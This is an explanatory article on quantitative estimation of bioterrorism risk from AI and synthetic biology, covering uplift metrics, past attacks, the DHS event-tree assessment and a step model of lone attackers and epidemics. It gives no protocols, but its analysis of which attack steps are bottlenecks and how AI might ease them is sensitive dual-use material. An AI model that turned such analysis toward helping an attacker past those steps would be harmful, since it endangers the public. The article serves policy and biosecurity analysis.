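# Quantitative risk assessment of dual-use AI and synthetic biology

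## What misuse risk means and how it can be measured

Quantitative risk assessment of dual-use AI and synthetic biology is the attempt to estimate numerically how likely someone is to use AI systems and modern biology to cause deliberate harm, and how large that harm would be. Governments want these estimates when deciding what research to restrict, and AI companies want them when deciding whether to release a model. Good estimates are hard to make because there have been few deliberate biological attacks to learn from, the tools change every few months, and people who plan attacks keep their progress secret.

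Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a reliable way to grow a virus would help both a vaccine maker and someone who wanted to start an outbreak. In *AI and Biorisk*, a Georgetown University explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, Batalis points out that many of the methods a misuse scenario would require are everyday laboratory techniques.

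Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts or organisms, often from DNA that a laboratory orders from a commercial supplier. Some specialists, including DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024) in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, now prefer the name "engineering biology". Researchers design something, build it, test it, learn from the result and repeat the cycle. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) that these techniques are not inherently harmful and that concern should focus on particular applications.

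### Language models and biological AI tools

Large language models (LLMs) are general-purpose systems that work through text. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that companies build on them to carry out multi-step tasks. In biology, an LLM can explain a paper, plan an experiment, write code to analyse its results or suggest why it failed. Biological AI tools are specialised models that learn from biological data to make predictions or designs. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 known protein structures and predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Other tools propose sequences for proteins that do not exist in nature.

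Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that LLMs mainly widen access to existing knowledge for people at every skill level, while biological AI tools mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they might let already capable actors make something worse than anything known today. On this view, LLMs chiefly affect the probability of an attack and biological AI tools chiefly affect its possible size, so a test built for one is of little use for assessing the other.

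AI agents have since made the distinction between chatbots and biological AI tools less clear. In 2023 Batalis wrote that novices were unlikely to gain much from biological AI tools, which required scientific and programming skill, unless chatbots learned to operate the tools for them. That has started to happen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a case in which Claude designed new protein binders on its own and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked, and another in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. But a laboratory still has to synthesise and evaluate a design before anyone knows, beyond the model's prediction, whether it has any practical use or poses any danger, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*,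 updated in November 2026.

### Risk as scenario, probability and consequence

The standard definition of risk comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote with nuclear reactors partly in mind, and reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does? Each answer to the first question is a scenario $s_i$, with a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole list:

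$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

People often define risk as "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. In biology, for example, a 10% chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, yet a health ministry would prepare for them quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, they ultimately proposed a family of curves.

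Two other parts of Kaplan and Garrick's scheme are important for misuse. First, they add a residual category for scenarios nobody has thought of and ask what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened yet. The analyst then has to put a number on these scenarios even though they remain unidentified. Second, they distinguish frequency, which describes the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower, blindfolded, from a basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. Nearly every figure for AI-assisted biological attack is a probability in this sense, because there haven't been enough such attacks to calculate a frequency.

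Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applies the triplet to biological misuse by pairing each scenario with a version in which the attacker also uses AI. AI adds to the risk if this version has a higher probability or a worse consequence, provided the other term does not fall by more. Walsh warns that the two terms are linked. A more dangerous agent is harder to obtain, which lowers the probability, while a more severe or unusual disease is likely to draw a stronger public health response, which lowers the consequence.

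### From hazard to risk

A hazard is a source of danger, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but only a small one to someone crossing it in a liner. A dangerous pathogen is also a hazard, and how much risk it poses depends on who can get it, what they want to do with it and what obstacles they face.

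AI adds two more terms, capability and uplift, which public discussion often confuses with risk. If a new model correctly answers 60 out of 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting and its predecessor answered 40, the new model is more capable. Measuring its uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who have a stated alternative, such as the older model or a search engine. If both groups finish their experiments equally often, uplift on that task is zero, however good the model's answers are.

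The 20 extra correct answers change the risk of misuse only if the lack of them was holding back someone who intends harm. In an invented example, 100 people intend harm. Ninety never obtain a laboratory or materials, nine have both but lack the manual skill to make an experiment work, and one is stuck on questions that the new model can answer. The extra answers help only that one person, who must still get past every later obstacle. If most of the 100 had been stuck on such questions, the same gain in capability would matter far more, even though the test score would be the same.

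Sandbrink notes that a chatbot may persuade more people to attempt an attack by making it look easier than it is. The number of attempts would then rise even if each one were as likely to fail as before.

### Relative and absolute uplift

Suppose a person with a given aim succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Relative uplift is the ratio of these rates, a threefold increase, and absolute uplift is the difference between them, two percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but the same result can sound more alarming when reported as a tripling than as a two-point increase.

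A ratio means little without the baseline. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the probability of success, but so does a rise from one in a million to three in a million, which adds only two chances in a million. Calculating how many more successes to expect from an absolute increase also requires the number of attempts. With 20 attempts in a decade, a rise from 1% to 3% increases the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.6. With a single attempt, the increase is from 0.01 to 0.03. A well-funded programme whose chance of success rises from 60% to 70% has a relative uplift of only 1.17, but its absolute uplift of ten percentage points is five times that of a person who goes from 1% to 3%.

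Walsh worked through an example using scores that biosecurity experts had given to written answers in an OpenAI trial, in which half of the 100 participants had an LLM as well as the internet. He treated each score as a stand-in for the probability of completing one of five steps, then multiplied the steps together in 10,000 simulated runs. The average chance of success was 0.5% without the LLM and 1.7% with it, which is 3.4 times as high and 1.2 percentage points more. If each success caused a notional 100,000 deaths, the expected toll per scenario would rise from 500 to 1,700.

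Walsh doesn't offer those figures as a forecast, and they shouldn't be read as one. The participants wrote plans but didn't carry them out, and OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between its two groups. Multiplying across five steps can also turn small, uncertain differences into a large ratio. An average advantage of about 28% at each step gives a final ratio of about 3.4 (1.28 to the fifth power).

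### Who might do it, and what counts as misuse

Chan and colleagues use "biosecurity" for preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and "biosafety" for protecting against accidental exposure or release in legitimate research. AI affects both, since a chatbot that leaves a safety precaution out of a protocol can endanger an honest user, as Batalis notes. But the risk of misuse has to be calculated differently from the risk of laboratory accidents, for which separate estimates exist, because misuse depends on the aims of an attacker, who may try another route when a safeguard blocks the first.

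The actors differ as well, and an estimate of uplift has no clear meaning until it names one.

Novices have little or no laboratory experience. An LLM can explain terms and procedures to them, but it has more trouble supplying tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written protocols leave out. Sandbrink's examples of tacit knowledge range from knowing the quirks of a particular set-up to the motor memory that comes with experience.

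Trained individuals have at least a university grounding in biology. Chan and colleagues think such people may gain more from an LLM than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Specialists who work in the relevant field would mostly gain speed and breadth.

Groups can pool skills, money and equipment, so they can act on better information more readily than one person can. But they also have to coordinate in secret. Sandbrink observes that this difficulty hampered even covert state programmes, and that automation might ease it by making teams smaller.

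Chan and colleagues expect the relative uplift for states to be small because states start from a high baseline. A modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms, given the specialists and infrastructure states already have.

Any category on this list can include insiders. They have legitimate access to a laboratory or system, so they can pass identity and authorisation checks that would stop an outsider, and safeguards inside an AI model are less effective against them.

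### How the question arose

The first organised concern about engineered organisms was accidents. In 1974 a group of scientists around the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause work that combined DNA from different species, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume. They agreed to continue under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Deliberate misuse became a prominent concern after the attacks of 2001. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, better known as the Fink Report of 2004, found that existing rules protected laboratory workers and the environment but did not address hostile use of the research itself. It proposed expert review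 for seven classes of experiment, such as those that would make a pathogen more harmful or harder to treat. The Academies' 2018 study covered synthetic biology and offered a way to rank capabilities by relative concern. In October 2023 a US executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Secretary of Defense to commission a study from the Academies on how AI can increase or reduce biosecurity risks. The order is no longer in force, as the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes, but the study went ahead.

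The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed biological AI tools on three tasks of increasing difficulty. Its committee judged that the tools could already design molecules such as toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. It found that they might model some narrow features relevant to modifying existing pathogens, but lacked the data to go much further. It found no tool that could design a virus from scratch and no dataset that could train one. It therefore concluded that such tools could not at that time be used to design and build a new self-replicating agent with epidemic or pandemic potential. Physical production remained a bottleneck regardless of what the software could do.

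This finding is narrower than many summaries suggest. The committee excluded general-purpose chatbots, saw no classified information and, according to the National Academies, did not intend its report as a threat assessment. The report therefore does not settle whether an LLM helps a novice.

The statement that no tool can design a virus is also out of date. Chan and colleagues describe later work in which two genome models, Evo and Evo 2, generated complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of these were viable in the laboratory. However, the models used a known phage as a template, and as of September 2026 Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to experimental validation. The narrower conclusion about pandemic agents still fits the published evidence.

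Researchers have six main kinds of evidence to draw on, and only some of them estimate a probability of harm at all.

| Kind of evidence | Quantity it estimates | Usual form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record | How often people have attempted or carried out attacks, and with what harm; a basis for baseline risk | Events per year, casualties per event |
| Step-by-step risk models | The chance that a given actor completes a whole route to harm, and the expected damage | A probability or a distribution of losses |
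| Tests of AI systems | Capability of the model, and how well its safeguards hold | Percentage of tasks solved or requests refused |
| Controlled trials with people | Uplift on defined tasks against a stated alternative | Difference or ratio between two groups |
| Expert forecasts | Degree of belief that a harmful event will happen in a stated period | Annual probability, with and without AI |
| Scoring schemes | Relative concern about a tool or research project | A rank or category |

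## Past attacks and earlier bioterrorism risk assessments

The record of past attacks is the natural place to look for a baseline, the risk that would exist without AI. Analysts have argued for decades about what conclusions that record can support.

### The record of attacks

Few people outside governments have carried out a biological attack, and none is known to have caused an epidemic. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, making 751 people ill but killing no one. In 2001 letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an army scientist and therefore an insider. States have done more harm. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, according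 to case studies cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025).

Counts of attempts vary widely with the definition. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Of these, 130 involved biological agents, and individuals made 48 of the 130. The historian Seth Carus looked only for terrorists with an interest in biological weapons and found 14 cases in the twentieth century. For Righetti's study, the researcher Rose Hadshar counted only people with a science degree who might plausibly have switched to an agent that could cause an epidemic, and found about two. All of these counts miss attempts that nobody noticed. Righetti suspects that successes are easier to observe than failures, in which case the databases make attackers look more competent than they are.

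The best-studied failure is that of Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. That is in the range of estimates for some state biological programmes, such as South Africa's ($30 million) and Iraq's ($80 million). Aum tried several biological agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, but despite its money and determination it lacked the practical skill to succeed. Its production probably suffered from contamination, and its attempts at spraying failed. It eventually turned to the nerve agent sarin, with which it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

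It is less clear how far this lesson applies today. Much of the evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and some experts Righetti interviewed think simpler methods and better teaching materials have since lowered it. Difficulty is also only one explanation for the small number of attacks. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because an epidemic would also kill their own supporters. A list of failed plots can't show whether a lack of skill or a lack of motive was the bigger obstacle.

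### What a quiet record rules out

Suppose that attacks of some kind occur at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The probability of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value that would leave only a 5% chance of such a quiet record:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

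No lone attacker has caused an epidemic in the past 50 years, so this calculation excludes rates above about 6% a year. Most debated estimates are much lower. Righetti's baseline, for example, is about 0.15% a year. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 95% if the true rate were 0.1% a year, and 61% if it were 1%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely would favour the lower one by only about three to two after seeing the record. Excluding a rate of 1% would take about 300 years without such an epidemic, and excluding 0.1% would take 3,000.

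Other standard formulas give a single best estimate instead of an upper bound, but they have the same problem. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, which gives $1/52$, or about 1.9% a year. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each and gives about 1%. Both figures are several times Righetti's, and they differ from each other only because of their starting assumptions, since the data contain no events.

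The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Far fewer people could have built a virus in 1976 than in 2026, so the early years are weak evidence about the present. If only the last 15 years are relevant, the upper bound rises to 20%.

The record supports only limited conclusions, for sceptics as well as for alarmed commentators. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy. The absence of epidemic attacks supports them against claims that such an attack is likely in a given year, but it is very weak evidence against a claimed annual chance of 1%.

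### Choosing a reference class

When an event has never happened, analysts estimate how likely it is from the rate in a reference class, a set of more common events that resemble it. Choosing a class is difficult because every event belongs to many. To estimate how often someone who could make a virus would also manage the rest of a plot, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, Righetti collected rates from several kinds of plot.

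| Reference class | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, all attempts to obtain one | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| Biological agents, all attempts | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| Biological agents, attempts by individuals | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Biological weapons, Carus's twentieth-century cases | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Plots to kill a US president since 1945 (success means at least injuring the target) | 2 of 32 | 6% |
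| Sophisticated high-value heists | 18 of 23 | 78% |

Estimates range from 6% to 78% across these groups of cases. Righetti treats the presidential plots as a lower bound, because presidents are heavily guarded, and the heists as an upper bound, because the thieves had more resources and the cases were probably selected for being impressive. The closest match is individuals seeking biological agents, but with only 48 cases, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 12% to 34%. Adding other kinds of cases would narrow that range, but they would be less similar to the scenario being assessed. Most of the individuals seeking biological agents were also after something easier to obtain than an epidemic virus.

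Estimates of intent vary even more. Righetti used past CBRN cases to estimate about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with a scientific degree. Assuming that epidemic terrorism is about as common as plots against US presidents gave 0.1. Some answers in a survey of experts and forecasters implied as many as 100, which he thought was unreasonably high and possibly the result of respondents misreading the question.

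The estimated rate depends as much on the denominator as on the choice of events. Righetti divides the 32 presidential plots by 400 million person-years. Dividing them by the whole US population since 1945, roughly 18 billion person-years, would give a rate about 45 times lower. A reference-class estimate is therefore hard to judge unless the analyst states who was counted and over what period. Using several classes, as Righetti does, at least shows whether a conclusion depends on a single class.

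### The dispute over laboratory accidents

Scientists had already run into this problem in debates over gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as spreading more easily, to study them. Experiments published in 2012 had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated the chance that such work would accidentally cause a pandemic.

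Lipsitch and Inglesby used records from US high-containment laboratories to estimate about a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would become infected. From epidemic models, they estimated a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a widespread outbreak per laboratory-year. Because they assumed such an outbreak would kill a very large number of people, they arrived at between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

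Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of the ferret experiments, replied in 2015. He estimated that an infection at his own facility would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range corresponds to once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of millions. Lynn Klotz, a biosecurity analyst, then challenged Fouchier's calculation. Righetti cites their exchange as an example of experts reaching vastly different conclusions from similar models.

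Much of the gap came from the first input, the chance of an infection in the laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, whereas Fouchier relied on the precautions in his own, including protective equipment, vaccination and isolation of exposed staff. Giving a careful laboratory credit for its precautions is reasonable, but multiplying their effects together assumes that they fail independently. Sometimes they fail together. For example, a worker who fails to notice an exposure won't go into isolation either. A figure of once in 33 billion years is more likely to result from leaving out a failure of this kind than to describe any real laboratory.

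The second input, the chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak, depended on how well a modified virus would spread between people and how quickly anyone would notice. Spread between ferrets is only indirect evidence of spread between people. The third input, the fatality rate, was uncertain because a virus that adapts to a new host may not remain as deadly.

The US government commissioned a much longer study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. Gryphon mainly compared the risks of modified strains with those of natural ones, because data on human error in laboratories were too limited to estimate absolute risk with confidence. That made the results easier to defend, but officials could not use a ratio to an unknown baseline to judge whether the total risk was acceptable.

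### The US bioterrorism risk assessment

A 2004 presidential directive ordered the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, which required it to estimate the risk of deliberate attack. Its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, used a method from nuclear reactor safety analysis.

The method uses an event tree, which starts from one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each branch has a probability that may depend on the branches before it. A complete path through the tree is a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the scenario's probability. The tree produces the list of scenarios, probabilities and consequences that Kaplan and Garrick described.

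The DHS tree had 17 stages, starting with how often terrorists would attempt an attack and continuing through their choices of target and agent. It included five points at which the authorities might intervene or detect the attack. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) explains the calculation. DHS analysed 28 agents separately, and the tree for one agent could in theory have up to 350 million paths, although many ended early because the attack failed. Experts supplied each probability as a range. A computer then drew 500 sets of values for each agent and calculated the mean number of deaths and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

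As a last step, DHS divided all the results by a constant so that the 28 means added up to 1, and did not publish the constant. A reader could learn that one agent accounted for, say, a fifth of the total risk, but not whether the total was ten deaths a year or ten thousand. The reviewers guessed that DHS had wanted to make its estimates seem less stark.

Those reviewers were a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, and DHS had asked for their advice. Their 2008 report, *A Call for Change*, found mathematical errors and unnecessary complexity, since using only the average of each expert's range would not have changed the analysis. The model of how disease spreads needed data that did not exist for any pathogen on the list. The committee unanimously advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed these faults.

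### Attackers who adapt

The committee's most important objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. An attacker, unlike an earthquake, may look for the weakest target. The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

In an invented example, experts judge that an attacker will choose route A with probability 70% and route B with probability 30%, and that the two would kill 100 and 50 people on average. The expected toll is 85. The government then buys a defence that cuts the toll from route A to 20. If the probabilities stay the same, the tree gives an expected toll of 29. But an attacker who can see the defence and wants to kill as many people as possible will switch to route B, killing 50 on average. The defence still helps, but much less than the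 tree implies.

Members of the committee made the case again in a journal. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, argued that a similar model would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001, because multiplying the small probabilities of that target and that weapon gives a negligible number. This argument is weaker than the one about adaptation, because any exact scenario looks improbable in advance, and a properly built tree adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios. Dividing the possibilities more finely therefore does not shrink the total.

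The committee proposed three alternatives. One treats the choices of attacker and government as decisions, and leaves probabilities for matters that neither controls. Another has three levels: the government invests in visible defences $d$, the attacker picks the most damaging attack $a$ in view of them, and the government responds with whatever measures $r$ its investments have made available. If $C$ is the damage, the government's problem is

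$$\min_{d}\;\max_{a}\;\min_{r}\; C(d, a, r)$$

The third is a model from game theory, the study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. It varies the expected consequences at random to reflect uncertainty about outcomes.

In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism. It said that only one of the alleged errors was a real mistake and that it had not affected the results. A simpler analysis run in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. DHS also maintained that intelligence analysts had already accounted for how terrorists think in their probabilities. It argued that the alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most damage, which the US government could not reliably predict even after years of modelling. A realistic version would require data on what attackers believe about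 consequences, and no such data existed.

Aum Shinrikyo's failures support DHS on that last point. Real attackers misjudge what will work, so a worst-case model can overstate the risk. But the reply about intelligence analysts is only a partial answer. An expert can allow for how terrorists are likely to respond to today's defences. Once that judgement has become a fixed number, though, it can't change when an official uses the model to test a new defence, and testing defences was one of the assessment's main purposes. Estimates of what a safeguard on one AI model achieves have the same limit if the attacker can switch to another model.

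The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the process emphasised vulnerabilities and high-consequence scenarios but gave little weight to what was known about adversaries' intent and capability, so it didn't show how worried anyone should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats. Balicer's *Introduction to Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* attributes the underlying difficulty to the data. Analysts have some information about pathogens and targets, but they also need to know about intent and how often different attacks occur.

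DHS continued the programme and promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. According to Parnell and colleagues, nothing in the 2008 edition would have changed the committee's verdict. The assessments were of some use to the government, which took likelihoods and losses from a combined 2011 terrorism assessment for its comparison of national hazards, according to a 2015 draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment*. AFCEA's *Planning for Surprise Permits DHS Pandemic Pivot* describes how DHS merged several existing efforts into a programme called PANTHR in October 2019, and how its scientists soon turned to studying the new coronavirus.

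But many of the intended users had paid little attention. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. They had directly informed two of 12 response plans. Officials said another seven had drawn on them indirectly, but could not document how. The remaining three had not used them, and for two of these the officials did not know the assessments existed. GAO recommended written rules on when to consult them. DHS agreed, but in 2016 it put the work on hold indefinitely while it developed new tools, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

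### The Lugar survey

In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of specialists in weapons proliferation, who put the chance of a CBRN attack in the next five years at 50%. Righetti cites this figure as the first in a series of such forecasts. The five years have passed, so the forecast can be compared with what happened.

No attack with mass fatalities followed in those five years. However, insurgents in Iraq set off several bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, and the forecast could be considered correct if those count as chemical attacks. The combined figure covers four kinds of weapon, so it is a poor guide to what the specialists expected from biological weapons.

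Even on the strict reading, five years without such an attack is weak evidence against a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 5% would have given that outcome a probability of 95%, less than twice the 50% implied by the specialists' forecast. A 50% chance over five years is equivalent to about 13% a year, and if that rate had continued for 20 years, the chance of no such attack would have been only about 6%. The specialists did not forecast that far ahead, and the risk may have fallen since. Still, two decades without such an attack are strong evidence against an annual rate of 13%, though they would barely affect an annual forecast of 0.1% or 1%.

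## Models that break an attack into steps

No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so analysts have to work out the probability of one from estimates of smaller parts. They usually estimate the chance that an attacker passes each step and multiply these chances, a method also used in the DHS event tree. Evidence about a single step is easier to find than evidence about a whole attack, and readers who doubt the result can see which estimate to change.

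### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, published a simple model of this kind, which they called a risk chain. If $N$ people intend harm and each has to pass $k$ steps with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, the expected number who get all the way through is

$$N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

Whether the greater risk comes from the many attackers with few resources or the few with a lot depends on the number of steps in the attack. Suppose there are 1,000 weak attackers who pass any given step 10% of the time, and ten strong ones who pass it 90% of the time (the numbers are invented). With five steps, the weak group produces 0.01 successes and the strong group about six. With two steps, the groups are almost level, at ten and eight. With one step, the weak group produces 100 successes and the strong group nine. A technology that removes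 steps can therefore shift most of the risk to the larger, less capable group, even if it doesn't help the strong attackers.

When some steps are harder than others, a tool can increase the overall chance of success most by helping with the hardest one. Raising a step's chance of success from 90% to 100% increases the overall chance by about a ninth, while raising it from 1% to 100%, if that were possible, would increase the overall chance a hundredfold.

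### A model of lone attackers and epidemics

Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, built on this idea in 2025. His model covers only individuals or groups of up to five people who, acting under nobody's orders, make a virus to start an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. The model excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many people working on its weapons, and the anthrax letters of 2001, because anthrax doesn't spread between people.

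He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most. He chose epidemics because few other biological attacks by individuals could kill on that scale. States and larger groups would need separate models, so he suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with the same capabilities.

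The model has six parameters:

- $A$, the number of people with a given education and enough money to buy the equipment
- $L$, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- $O$, the share of those who could also deal with real-world obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police
- $R$, the share of the people still left who would try in a given year, which means at least a month of serious effort
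- $E$, the chance that a release causes an epidemic
- $D$, the number of deaths if it does

He estimates the first four separately for three groups $g$. They are people with a PhD in wet-lab biology (physical laboratory work, as opposed to work on a computer), people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money. The expected number of deaths a year is

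$$\Big(\sum_{g} A_g \, L_g \, O_g \, R_g\Big) \times E \times D$$

### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of the number of people is based on the best data. US universities award roughly 3,000 relevant PhDs a year. Righetti counts 16 years of graduates instead of the 45 in a working life, because fewer people took such degrees in the past and old skills go out of date. He then removes the roughly 40% who could not afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives around 100,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after checking against private sources. A similar calculation gives 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

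Experts disagree far more about laboratory success. Some of those he interviewed thought even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices. He also drew on a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts). Their median answers implied a chance of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates.

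As a rough check, he treated the work as 14 difficult steps and borrowed error rates from other fields. At the 3% error rate found in surgery, a person would complete all 14 steps 65% of the time. At 16%, a standard figure for complex tasks, they would do so 9% of the time. He settled on success rates of 20% for PhDs (90% range 5% to 50%) and 1% for STEM graduates (0.1% to 4%).

Success also depends on how long people keep trying. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, drawing on past terrorist plots, the survey, and studies of diets and New Year's resolutions. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. But by the survey's median estimates, a STEM graduate would have only a 0.8% chance of success after three months, against 7% after a year. About 63% of the predicted successes therefore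 come from the few who would keep going for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI system would have to help people within the first three to six months, before most of them give up.

The operational parameter is the share of people who succeed, although the summary tables describe it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the section that derives it, a success rate of 65% reduces the 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus to 22,000 who could also carry out an attack. This is also the only reading under which PhDs do better than novices, as the text says they should. The value for novices is less clear because it is given as 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text.

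The attempt rate has the weakest evidence, for the reasons discussed under reference classes above. The model uses 0.3 attempts a year per million capable PhDs, 0.03 per million STEM graduates and 0.01 per million others. PhDs get a higher rate because they are more aware that the option exists and have more reason to expect success.

He estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three judgements: 40% that known designs could cause one, 50% that the attacker identifies such a design, and 80% that releasing it then causes an epidemic. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He withheld part of the reasoning because it might help an attacker.

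The average death toll of 2.5 million is estimated mainly from the history of natural epidemics. Most of the methods he compared give averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. A few very rare events account for much of the average, so leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### Two thresholds and their effect

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI systems crossed two capability thresholds, each defined by a study that someone could run.

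In the first study, 100 STEM graduates would have three months and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza. One group would use the best AI systems available, without refusals, and the other would have the internet and AI systems from 2023. AI crosses the first threshold, which he calls "AI Lab Coach", if it raises the success rate by ten percentage points. It crosses the second, "AI Ops Coach", if STEM graduates using AI can write an attack plan in two weeks that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

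If AI crosses both and nobody adds safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% [0.02% to 1.4%] to about 1.0% [0.15% to 13%]. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year [146 to 35,000] to 14,000 [1,200 to 305,000]. The brackets show 90% credible intervals, the ranges he thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

Readers can check this by hand using the rounded inputs. The table uses 26% for the novices' operational success, and an arrow marks each value that changes once AI crosses the thresholds.

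| | Wet-lab PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success ($O$) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people ($A \times L \times O$) | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million a year ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
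| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0081 attacks a year before and 0.0568 after. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the published results. Multiplying again by 2.5 million gives 4,100 and 28,400 deaths, about twice the published figures.

PhDs account for about three-quarters of the attacks in the baseline. Once AI crosses the thresholds, they account for only a fifth, and STEM graduates account for 60%. Sandberg and Nelson's chain predicts this shift when a hard step becomes easier.

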